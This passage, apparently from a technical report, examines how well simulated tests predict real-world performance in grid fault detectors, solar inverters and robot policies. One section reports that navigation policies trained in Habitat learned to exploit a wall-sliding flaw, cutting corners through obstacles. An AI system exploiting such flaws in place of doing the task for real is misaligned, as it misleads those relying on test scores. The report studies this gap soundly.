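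The figures of 11% to 17% do not translate directly into false disconnections on a real grid. They are based on a detector's raw signals, which a relay would normally combine with other checks. The simulated fault also vanishes by itself, whereas breakers on a real grid usually end a fault by opening, so the disturbance that follows would look different. The real rate could therefore be higher or lower.

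The time before the fault is closer to ordinary operation, but faults begin between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds into an episode, so all 9,022 episodes together contain only about 50 minutes of it. The convolutional network gave a false signal before the fault in 0.104% of episodes, or about nine, which is one every five or six minutes. The trees gave about one in the whole dataset. These minutes come from thousands of different random grids, and a detector might give false signals on a few unusual grids and none on the rest. Even so, a relay has to run for years without a false signal, and 50 minutes is far too short to show that a detector could do that.

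### Four grids and a change of conditions

*PROTECT-90* also covers only one grid layout, and its test faults come from the same random ranges as its training faults. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) covers four simulated grids, from 20 to 345 kV, and tests models on each under a familiar and a shifted condition. In the familiar condition, the faults and the grid's operating state vary at random. Of these episodes, 70% are for training, 15% for choosing between models and 15% for testing. The shifted condition keeps the grid's layout but uses a single fixed operating state and a predefined list of fault settings. Its cases are used only for testing.

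The benchmark scores detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fault windows and the share of fault-free windows that the detector classifies correctly. A detector that always reports a fault scores 0.5, because it gets every fault window right and every fault-free window wrong.

On a simple double-line grid, with measurements from one end of the faulted line, a random forest did best of the learned models on the validation episodes. In the shifted condition, its balanced accuracy was 0.499, while a plain overcurrent threshold scored 0.916 on the same cases. The threshold rule reports a fault when the largest phase current exceeds a fixed value set on the training data.

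The forest reported a fault in nearly every window, so it missed almost no faults but gave a false alarm in almost every fault-free window. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest that the new conditions may have changed the magnitude of the forest's inputs, which are summary statistics such as each channel's average and maximum, but they did not isolate the cause. A change in magnitude can't be the whole explanation, because the overcurrent threshold also depends on the magnitude of the current and still performed well.

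This doesn't show that simple thresholds are better in general. On the 345 kV grid, the threshold led by only 0.914 to 0.886. When validation picked a deep network instead of a forest, the learned detector mostly did well in the shifted condition, scoring about 0.99 on the same double-line grid with measurements from both ends of the line. But validation picked the forest in eight of the 12 detection comparisons, and in several of those the forest's score then fell to about 0.5. Scores from familiar simulated conditions were therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector, even though the final test was also simulated.

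Some scores improved in the shifted condition. On the double-line grid, with measurements from both ends, the average error in locating a fault fell from 16.1% of the line's length to 5.2%. The shifted cases have one operating state and only five fault positions, so the model had to cope with much less variety. The improvement is therefore not evidence of robustness, since conditions that differ from the training data can also be easier.

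The benchmark also tests zero-shot transfer by training deep networks on many randomly generated grids at one voltage level, then testing them on the four reference grids without further training. Detection transferred best, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.87 to 0.98 in most cases. But with measurements from only one end of the line, models trained at 345 kV fell to about 0.50 on all the lower-voltage grids.

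The models' ability to name the fault type carried over much less well. Even with measurements from both ends, models trained at 345 kV scored only 0.27 to 0.36 on the lower-voltage grids, where chance is 0.14 or less. Further training on the new grid raised the scores to between 0.66 and 0.83. The ability to locate the fault barely carried over. With measurements from one end, the average error was 27% to 34% of the line's length, about the same as always guessing the average position in the training data.

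The poor result for fault type is surprising, because the Western Interconnection classifier learned fault types on a simulated 14-node grid and did fairly well on real recordings. Part of the reason may be that the group rescaled each voltage and current channel separately within every window in the transfer tests. This removes differences in size between the phases, which the western classifier relied on. If so, the choice of inputs matters more for transfer than the realism of the simulator, but the benchmark did not test this explanation.

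Pre-training on other grids also helped little once a model could train on the new grid. In 66 of 72 comparisons between pre-trained models and models trained only on the new grid, the difference was within the variation between training runs.

Unlike the 90 kV dataset, the benchmark includes harmless switching events, but its fault-detection test leaves them out and takes all its fault-free windows from just before or after a fault. A separate event-detection task includes switching but counts detecting it as correct. In another task, models sort windows into as many as 23 classes, including faults and switching events, and the best learned models scored about 0.64 to 0.78. That average does not measure how often a model mistakes switching for a fault, which a protection engineer would need to know.

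### Real recordings from the French grid

Switching is common in real recordings. The French transmission operator RTE has published 12,053 recordings from its 90 kV lines, each with three voltages and three currents over about 3.3 seconds. The recordings are unlabeled, and RTE selected them from a larger set by waveform shape (Presvôts and Prevost, 2024, *Electrical Signals Databases*).

Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, ran a detector on all of them. The detector uses hand-written rules and no trained model. It treats the first dozen cycles of a recording as normal operation and looks for later departures, such as imbalance between phases, current returning through the earth, higher current or lower voltage. Each sign adds to a score, and veto rules block patterns more typical of switching. A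 faster branch checks for the abrupt start of a ground fault.

The detector reported a fault in 5,959 recordings, or 49.4%. Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 300 recordings by hand and found 141 correct detections, 37 false ones, 5 missed faults and 117 correct rejections. Recall was therefore 96.6% and precision 79.2%. Specificity, the share of fault-free recordings that the detector correctly rejected, was 76.0%. The false detections were mainly switching events and other brief disturbances that resemble faults.

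Not all 37 false detections would have been false trips, because a detection also counted as false if the fault was real but the detector put its start at the wrong time. The reviewers saw the detector's answer alongside the waveform, which could have swayed them in doubtful cases. The study also describes no separate set of recordings for tuning the rules, so the detector may score somewhat lower on new recordings.

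The percentages also describe only the reviewed sample, not the whole archive, because the sample was stratified. Oelhaf and colleagues drew recordings separately from each branch of the detector and from those it had rejected, then added others. This is a sensible way to examine every part of the detector, but the totals depend on how many recordings came from each part. For example, a branch for medium-confidence cases was wrong in 19 of 33 reviewed detections. The detector's overall precision is higher than 79.2% if that branch is rarer in the archive than in the sample, and lower if it is more common.

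The detector had reported a fault in 59% of the reviewed recordings but only 49% of the archive. Weighting the reported and rejected groups by their shares of the archive changes recall to about 95% and specificity to about 82%. These estimates are rough because the weighting ignores the mix of branches within each group. Even perfect weights would give rates only for recordings that RTE selected by shape, not for everything a relay would encounter on the French grid.

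### What the simulated detectors have not met

The French detector's false alarms come mainly from independent disturbances, in which the grid changes abruptly but needs no protection. The detectors trained on *PROTECT-90* have never encountered such events. Their false-trip rates come from healthy operation just before a fault and from the moments after one. Simulating more faults would add only more of these same fault-free windows.

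A false-trip rate of 0.1% per window and a false-alarm rate of 24% per recording have different units, so the contrast between them is less stark than it looks. A closer comparison is between the 24% and the 11% to 17% of simulated episodes that contained a spurious signal, but these figures also come from different detectors and different kinds of disturbance. We can't infer from them how a learned detector would do on French switching events.

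One concern is that the boosted trees' features include sudden changes from one sample to the next and the amount of high-frequency energy, and switching can produce both without any fault. Oelhaf and colleagues say the features need separate validation on switching events, and they do not claim that the detectors are ready for deployment.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a score for a learned fault detector on the French recordings, though researchers have applied learning methods to them for other purposes. *Unsupervised Clustering for Fault Analysis in High-Voltage Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar items without labels, to sort all 12,053 recordings into 15 clusters. An expert labelled 204 recordings, 100 chosen at random before the clustering and the rest drawn from each cluster afterwards. In the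 better of two versions, 72% of the labelled recordings belonged to the most common type in their cluster. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because there were only about 14 labelled recordings per cluster. The study does not measure false or missed trips.

Gravot, Torregrosa and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Data Analysis for fault classification on transmission lines*, came closer. They also used K-means, on features that describe the shape of the current signals. They applied the method to RTE field records without retuning it and report that it generalised well. But the method sorts faults into types and does not separate faults from other events, so the results provide no evidence about security.

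It would be fairly easy to test the simulation-trained detectors directly on the French recordings, which have the same nominal voltage and 6,400 Hz sampling rate as the simulated dataset. The detectors use 48 channels from eight measuring points, while each French recording has six channels from one point, so researchers would first have to retrain them on data from a single point. They could then run the detectors on the 300 reviewed recordings and compare the false alarms with those of the hand-written rules.

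For future work, Oelhaf and colleagues propose training models on the labels their detector produces for the French recordings. This would supply thousands of real examples, but about one in five of the reviewed detections was wrong, mostly because of switching and similar events. A model trained on such labels could learn to treat switching as a fault, and testing it against labels from the same detector would count those mistakes as correct.

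## Solar inverters that passed their tests and misread real faults

Fault detectors trained on simulated waveforms are still research models, so there is no record of how they behave with thousands of them running on a working grid. Solar inverters, which turn a plant's direct current into the grid's alternating current, do have such a record. An inverter also measures the grid's voltage and stops supplying power if the measurements cross certain limits. Since 2016, inverters in the United States have repeatedly stopped during ordinary faults when they should have kept running, even though they had passed certification tests or planners had accepted simulation models of their plants.

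Engineers wrote the rules for these inverters by hand, as they do for a conventional relay, rather than using machine learning. The case still matters because an inverter, like a fault classifier, has to interpret a distorted waveform within milliseconds, and people trusted it to do so on the basis of artificial tests and simulations.

### A false frequency reading in California

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California. It caused 15 faults that day, four of which led to a loss of solar power. In the worst, at 11:45, two phases of a 500 kV line short-circuited. Protection cleared the fault in two and a half cycles, or about 42 milliseconds, but solar plants over a wide area cut their output by 1,178 MW. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), prepared by a joint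 task force with WECC, the plants' inverters stopped in response to what they measured, and the fault itself did not cut off any of the plants.

About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters miscalculating the grid's frequency. The North American grid runs at 60 Hz, and a large drop in frequency means that generation has fallen far short of demand. An inverter tracks the frequency with a phase-locked loop, a control that synchronizes an internal wave with the grid's voltage. When two phases touch, their voltages move closer together and the waves suddenly shift in time. A loop that calculates frequency almost instantaneously can register this shift as a change in frequency.

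A simplified calculation shows how small the shift can be. If the wave slips back by Δθ degrees during a measuring window of T seconds, the apparent change in frequency is:

Δf = −Δθ / (360 × T)

With a 10-millisecond window, a slip of 11 degrees lowers the apparent frequency by about 3 Hz, to 57 Hz. The affected inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, and the lost generation caused even that dip.

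To fix this, the manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed that inverters should wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds before tripping on high frequency. A phase shift during a fault lasts a fraction of a second, so it can no longer cause a trip by itself. The delay also makes inverters slower to respond when the frequency really is that low.

The instant trip came from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard. Its table listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below, which many manufacturers took to mean that an inverter must trip at once. NERC recommended reviewing whether the standard should make clear that generators may trip at these frequencies but do not have to.

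Certification didn't resolve the confusion. The US electrical code required inverters to be listed under UL 1741, a testing standard that drew on rules for generators smaller than 10 MW on local distribution networks. Many of those rules favoured switching off, because one of the main concerns was that a small generator might keep part of a network live after the utility had disconnected it. Large plants on the transmission grid need to stay connected during a disturbance, so for them the certificate was evidence that the inverter suited a different use.

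Another 450 MW or so was lost through momentary cessation, in which an inverter stops supplying current while the voltage is outside a set range, typically 90% to 110% of normal. These inverters measured the voltage correctly and did what their settings specified, but they took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped because of excess current on the direct-current side, for reasons that the manufacturers were still investigating when the report came out. (The three figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the total.)

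Engineers found the frequency error when inverter manufacturers fed their equipment the waveforms that substations had recorded during the fault. One inverter model calculated a frequency very close to its 57 Hz trip setting. The local utility and the grid operator also searched for similar losses and found 11 events between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire. The fault type is known for ten of them, and the only phase-to-phase fault among these caused by far the largest loss.

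### Texas models that left out the cause of the trip

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, and connected one phase to ground. A breaker cleared the fault within three cycles. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) puts the total loss of generation at 1,340 MW, with 192 MW lost at the gas plant, 36 MW at wind plants and 1,112 MW at solar plants up to 200 miles away.

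This time there were several causes. Some phase-locked loops lost synchronization with the grid, and some inverters tripped on voltage spikes lasting less than a cycle. Momentary cessation occurred again, and the central controller at some plants interfered with the recovery. In June 2022, another fault near Odessa led to a loss of about 2,500 MW, including about 1,700 MW of solar, for many of the same reasons.

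Before a plant connects to the grid, its owner supplies a simulation model that planners use to study how the plant will respond to faults. These studies had not revealed the problems in Texas. Planners mostly use positive-sequence simulation, which treats the three phases as balanced and calculates in steps of about a quarter of a cycle. This is efficient for a large grid, but it misses faster events and those that affect the phases differently. NERC and Texas RE listed nine causes of tripping from this and earlier events and judged that positive-sequence simulation could accurately represent one of them, whereas electromagnetic-transient simulation could represent eight.

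A more detailed simulator doesn't help, however, if the plant model leaves out the function that causes the trip. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already had electromagnetic-transient models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants. It had not tested the quality of many of them, because its stricter requirements applied only to newer plants. The tests it did run did not show the tripping that occurred at several plants on 9 May. The models appeared to lack the protective functions, thresholds and hard-coded logic that caused the trips. When the report came out, ERCOT had not yet compared each model with its plant's recorded behaviour, so the number of models that would have failed is unknown.

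NERC and Texas RE distinguish a model's fidelity (whether it includes the plant's relevant functions) from its quality (whether its parameters match the installed equipment). A model could have every parameter right and still fail to predict a trip caused by a protection function it doesn't include.

Manufacturers knew about the missing functions because they had built them into the inverters, but the information did not reach the people running the studies. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficincies*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, attributes many such modelling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. Audits did not catch the problem because auditors checked documents about a plant's settings rather than whether the plant stayed connected. Many owners did not know that their inverters had responded abnormally until ERCOT asked them,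 and some classed the trips as correct operation because the controls had followed their programmed logic.

### Replaying events to check the model

A planner can look for such omissions by replaying a real disturbance in the simulator. The planner reconstructs the state of the grid just before the event, including which plants and lines were in service, and then applies the recorded disturbance. The planner then compares the simulated voltages, frequency and power with the recordings and investigates any large difference. If the real plants tripped and the simulated ones did not, the model is incomplete or wrong.

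NERC's standard MOD-033 requires planning coordinators, the bodies that study the reliability of a region's future grid, to make this kind of comparison. NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025) defines model validation as comparing measurements with simulation results to see how closely the model's behaviour matches. The requirement goes back to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025), FERC directed that planners simulate actual events and modify any model whose output is not accurate enough.

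NERC wrote the revised version, MOD-033-3, as part of a set of standards after FERC called in 2023 for better rules on inverter-based plants. NERC petitioned FERC to approve the new version (Federal Register, 2026). PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves Solar-Wind Modeling Rules to Prevent Blackouts* reports that FERC has approved it and that validation is required every 24 months. If a planner finds a deficiency in a plant's model and reports it to the owner, a companion standard requires the owner to address it (NERC, *Consideration of Issues and Directives*, 2025).

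Replaying an event tests only the behaviour that the event triggers. A replay of the Blue Cut fault could expose the frequency error but might not reveal the overvoltage trips later seen in Texas. Two errors in a model can also cancel out in one event but not in the next, so a corrected model needs to be tested on an event that wasn't used to correct it.

A study of a real fault can still omit its main effect, as the Blue Cut task force's simulations did. The task force placed a phase-to-phase fault at the actual location and assumed that every solar plant in the study area would stop supplying current below 90% voltage. About 4,013 MW of solar output stopped this way in the simulation, compared with about 450 MW in reality. The task force intended this as a worst case, so the difference is not a prediction error. But its software could not represent the false frequency reading, which had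 caused the largest loss on the day, so the task force left it out and assumed that the new settings would solve it.

NERC and Texas RE asked ERCOT to recreate the May event and a smaller one from June 2021 in a detailed model of the whole Texas grid. They acknowledged that this would take significant work and might require better tools and more staff.

The problem persisted in 2025. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* counts ten large disturbances since 2016, with a combined unexpected loss of nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. The number of inverter-based plants also grew, so individual plants did not necessarily become less reliable. But NERC names poor modelling and study practices as contributing causes. In May 2025 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious type. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource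 Performance and Modeling* (2025) says that planning had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not replicate them.

### Learning the difference between the model and the grid

If planners can't find the missing part of a model, they could try to learn its effect from measurements. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, propose a way to do this. The team, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, keeps the operator's physical model and trains a neural network to predict its errors:

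corrected response = operator model's response + predicted error

An operator would obtain training data by simulating a recorded disturbance and subtracting the simulated response from the measured one. The network learns how this difference changes over time. In the experiments, it used one second of past differences to predict the next half second, then used those predictions as input to predict further ahead.

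Mukherjee and colleagues tested three types of network on a standard 68-bus test grid. After training on 1,000 simulated disturbances, the networks reduced the operator model's overall error by about 86% to 88%. The team then changed the grid and updated the networks with 50 new disturbances, after which the reduction was about 77% to 85%. It is unclear from the paper whether the team measured this second result on disturbances outside those 50.

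The "actual" grid in these experiments was also a simulation. It had the same kinds of generators and inverters as the operator's model but different parameters, including less inertia and weaker damping, so its oscillations died away more slowly. The results show that a network can correct one simulation to match another that differs in this way. Using a simulated grid is a sensible first test because the researchers know the right answer, but it does not measure how well the method would work on a real grid.

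The network would probably not have predicted the loss at Blue Cut. The simulated disturbances were sudden changes in load, not short circuits, and the experiments did not include inverters that trip on a false reading. The simulation also recorded one value every 10 milliseconds, which is how long the affected inverters took to trip. Training only on smooth oscillations gave the network no basis for predicting a sudden loss of hundreds of megawatts.

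The method also needs the first second of measured differences from each new event. It could help follow a disturbance already under way, but a planner studying a hypothetical fault has no such measurements. Mukherjee and colleagues also note practical difficulties such as noisy or missing data and the need to match the simulation to the grid's state before the event. They say operators should test an updated network on held-out disturbances before using it.

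### What carries over to learned classifiers

The inverter failures show how a device can pass a test and then fail on an input the test left out. A test that gradually lowered the frequency of a clean sine wave would not have shown how an inverter responds to a sudden phase shift, just as tests on *PROTECT-90* can't show how a detector responds to switching.

Many devices can also fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure. As an invented example, suppose 100 solar plants of 12 MW each wrongly disconnect in 1% of faults, for an average loss of 12 MW per fault. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more plants disconnect during the same fault is less than one in ten million. But if the plants have identical inverters and measure the same waveform, they all disconnect together in 1% of faults and the grid loses 1,200 MW, even though the average error rate is the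 same. Real plants fall somewhere in between, partly because the phase shift weakens with distance from the fault.

Simultaneous errors are especially dangerous because grid operators size their reserves to cover the largest loss they expect from a single event. A classifier with an error rate low enough to be safe on one line could therefore be unsafe on hundreds if every copy makes the same mistake in the same storm.

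Buying from several manufacturers may not be enough to prevent this. The Blue Cut investigation gathered data on 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). Most installed inverters nevertheless had the same voltage limits for momentary cessation. Classifiers that different companies trained on the same simulated data could also share a weakness. In the *PROTECT-90* results, three detectors with different designs all missed the most trips among the faults with the highest resistance, which is weak evidence of a shared weakness. But high-resistance faults may just be harder to detect, and nobody has measured how often such detectors would fail together on a real grid.

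The analogy is weaker in other respects. The 15,000 MW total is a poor guide to how often a device will misread a fault, because it includes inverters that measured the grid correctly but had unsuitable settings. It also can't be turned into an error rate, because it comes from investigations of large losses and not from a count of all the faults that inverters rode through.

Repairing a neural network would also be different. Once engineers had found the inverters' false frequency reading, they could explain it and prevent the trip with a time delay. A neural network may have no single setting that corresponds to its mistake. Developers can retrain it on the waveform it got wrong, but this may change its behaviour on other waveforms, so they would have to repeat the earlier tests. On the other hand, new software may be easier to install than new hardware. At least one manufacturer told the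 Blue Cut task force that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop using momentary cessation.

Learned classifiers are also easier than inverters to test on real events. An inverter's response changes the voltage and current around it, so a full replay needs a model of the grid. A classifier's output does not affect the waveform until someone or something acts on it, so a developer can run the classifier on recorded faults before any utility installs it, provided the recordings contain the measurements it needs. The recordings also need to include difficult cases. Eleven of the 15 faults on the day of the Blue Cut fire caused no recorded loss of solar output, so a developer who had tested an inverter on only one of those eleven would probably have found nothing wrong.

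## Robots: when simulated success predicts real success

Roboticists can run the same controller in a simulator and on a real machine, from the same starting position, hundreds of times, which a utility can't do. Robotics therefore has the most direct measurements of the sim-to-real gap. These measurements still take a lot of labor. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robots, notes that for each real trial someone has to set up the scene, reset it afterwards, watch for danger and judge the result.

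A robot's controller, which roboticists call a policy, takes in sensor readings and outputs the robot's next movement. The two main ways to train a policy in simulation so that it also works on a real robot are to vary the simulator widely and to fit the simulator more closely to the hardware.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation is a training method that allows for errors in the simulator. The developer gives each uncertain property, such as friction, the weight of an object or the delay in a motor, a range of possible values. Every training run uses new random values from those ranges, so the policy must cope with all of them to do well. If the real robot behaves like a simulated one with values in those ranges, the policy should work on it too.

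The ranges are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, they may exclude reality, and if they are too wide, the task may be too hard to learn. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. The team, at OpenAI, trained its policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out with five robotic fingers. The ranges grew as follows:

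1. Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand, so every range has zero width.
2. The program picks one property, fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does.
3. When it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the limit outwards. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the limit back in.
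4. The policy continues training on the new ranges, and the program returns to step 2.

By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 49 to 66 mm. The policy had trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

In the real-world test, the hand had to complete a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled one. The best policy finished the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. It relied on sensors inside the cube to track the faces. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished. With only ten trials, the 20% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

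The team also tested policies on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The team ran 500 simulated trials and ten real ones for each policy.

| How the developers set the ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
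| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Of the first two policies, the one with the higher simulated score did far worse on the real hand. The simulated test drew its conditions from the manually set ranges, which the first policy had also trained on. Tests on *PROTECT-90* have the same weakness.

The vision model, which estimates the cube's position and orientation from camera images, is a more extreme case. When trained without randomised images, it had an average orientation error of 4.0° in simulation but 128.8° on real images, which made it useless in reality. Training with randomised images raised the simulated error to 6.5° but cut the real error to 7.8°.

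### Fitting the simulator to the hardware

The rigid parts of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, are easy to simulate. Its joints are harder, because each motor acts through a spring and several layers of software and electronics add delays. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues therefore learned a model of the motors from measurements (*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, 2019).

The researchers made the robot move its feet up and down at various speeds and pushed it around by hand. They recorded all 12 joints 400 times a second for less than four minutes, which produced over a million samples. They then trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors, and used it in the simulator in place of a conventional motor model.

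On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor that responds instantly. When the robot moved under its newly trained policies, the network's error rose to 0.97, probably because these movements differed from the ones in the recordings. The idealised motor's error rose to 5.74.

A policy trained in this simulator drove the real ANYmal robot at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than the robot's previous record and close to the 1.58 m/s reached in simulation. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried. The robot fell over before completing a step when its policy had been trained with the idealised motor, or with a conventional model that the team had tuned for more than a week.

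Hwangbo and colleagues also used some randomisation, training on 30 simulated versions of the robot with the masses of its parts varying by up to 15%. The success therefore isn't due to the motor model alone. But the training procedure was the same for all three motor models, so the comparison between them is good evidence that the simulator most needed to be accurate about the motors.

Training in simulation has since become the standard way to develop walking controllers. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes the same type of robot climbing onto a platform 0.9 m high and choosing its own way across obstacles. By contrast, the leading general-purpose policies for robot arms, which follow written instructions, learn mainly from recordings of real robots, and as of 2026 researchers use simulation largely to evaluate them. Simulators can handle rigid objects, but soft objects and complicated contacts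 remain hard to simulate.

### Nine navigation models and a flaw in the walls

A simulator used for evaluation has to predict how well policies will do in reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed judging simulators by this ability rather than by how realistic they look. They measured it as the correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies.

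The task was to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room with cardboard obstacles. The team arranged the room in three ways and made a 3D scan of each for Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator. They ran nine models on five routes in each arrangement, three times in simulation and three times on the robot, for 810 runs in all. The robot runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

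The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with settings close to those of a 2019 competition held in Habitat. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and simulation ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One reason was that a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Video games often do this to make movement smoother for human players. Models trained with sliding learned to exploit it, cutting corners by pressing into walls and taking routes that effectively passed through obstacles. The real robot stopped as soon as its bumper touched something.

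Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and reduced wrongly ordered pairs on the second measure from nine to five.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the settings that gave the best correlation and then reported it for the same nine models in the same room. A fairer test would have used new models. Even without the tuning, a sample as small as nine would make a correlation of 0.844 compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97. The best setting also had no random error, which is odd because real robots do not move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of this error may not match reality. Still, removing the sliding fixed a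 known mistake, so at least part of the improvement is likely to be real.

A later experiment on robot hands and arms found an even larger change in the correlation between simulated and real performance. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), it rose from −0.475 to 0.895 when the researchers replaced a general benchmark with simulations that closely matched their real tests. With the general benchmark, methods that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots.

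### SIMPLER and the cost of a wrong ranking

SIMPLER is a set of simulated tasks, such as picking up a drink can or opening a drawer, for two common robot arms. Li, Hsu and colleagues built it to test policies trained on real data (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the same path as the real arm. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and arm to the real ones.

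Li and colleagues wanted a measure that would penalise serious ranking mistakes more than trivial ones. If two policies succeed 70% and 71% of the time, swapping them hardly matters, and the difference may be chance anyway. Their measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), works as follows, where R is a policy's real success rate:

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

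MMRV = the average, over all policies i, of the largest violation(i, j)

An MMRV of 0 means that every pair of policies is in the right order. Across six policies and three tasks on one of the arms, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average correlation of 0.924.

These results did not carry over well to newer policies. *AutoEval* (2025) reports a policy that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an aubergine in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real tests of five recent policies, and SIMPLER's average correlation was only 0.402. The best, REALM, reached 0.785, which rose to 0.878 after the researchers trained the policies a little more in the simulator.

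The drop from 0.924 to 0.402 is hard to interpret because the robot and tasks also differed. A single correlation of 0.4 across only five policies would also be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.95. But the aubergine case points the same way, and a plausible explanation is that policies differ in how sensitive they are to the simulator's remaining flaws. Predictivity therefore depends on the policies and tasks as well as the simulator, and researchers need to measure it again when any of these change.

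### Scanned rooms and generated video

The newest simulators take less work to build. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a few minutes of video into a simulated scene. It represents the room as many small coloured discs, adjusts them until the rendered views match the video, and uses a physics simulator for movement and contact. Creating a scene usually takes less than an hour. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) applies a similar method to soft objects and reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real performance.

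Other teams replace the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a policy receives an image and outputs a movement, and the network generates the next image. This repeats for 30 seconds of simulated time. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then scores the result from 0 to 5. The model can give partial credit when the video goes wrong, for example when an object vanishes after the robot has correctly picked it up. Jeon and colleagues compared the scores with results from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots in many places.

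*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes another video simulator, with 90 real sessions for each of six policies. Its task was easier because it received each policy's whole sequence of movements and only had to predict the outcome. The sequences probably came from the real sessions, in which case they already reflected what the robot had seen there.

| Simulator and source | Policies | Real tests | Correlation |
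|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Up to 189 runs per policy | 0.92 |
| SIMPLER (*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*) | 5 | 1,115 runs in total, shared with REALM | 0.40 |
| REALM (same source) | 5 | Same runs | 0.79 |
| PolaRiS (Jain and colleagues) | 4 | 120 runs per policy | 0.90 |
| RoboWorld (Jeon and colleagues) | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | 0.99 |
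| Video simulator (*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*) | 6 | 540 runs in total | 0.98 |

RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 would be hard to get by luck, even with only eight policies, and it is based on 4,186 generated runs across many tasks and places. Video simulators have also improved quickly. As recently as late 2025, Jain and colleagues found that an openly available simulator often produced nonsensical video when the robot touched an object, and that it clearly misranked policies.

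PolaRiS has a different limitation, which is that it tests a slightly altered version of each policy. Its simulated results correlated too weakly with real ones to rank policies reliably until the team trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations. These came from other scenes and tasks, so they did not teach the policy the test itself, but a developer who wants evidence about one exact model would have to show that the extra training makes no difference.

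Using any simulator repeatedly to select policies is also risky, because the more policies a developer tries, the more likely it is that the top one scored well thanks to something that doesn't exist in reality. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw. The ability to slide along walls in Habitat is such a flaw.

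### A correct ranking with the wrong success rates

Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with real ones, because a perfect correlation only requires the points to lie on some rising straight line. Here are two made-up simulators that each score the same three policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 78% |
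| B | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
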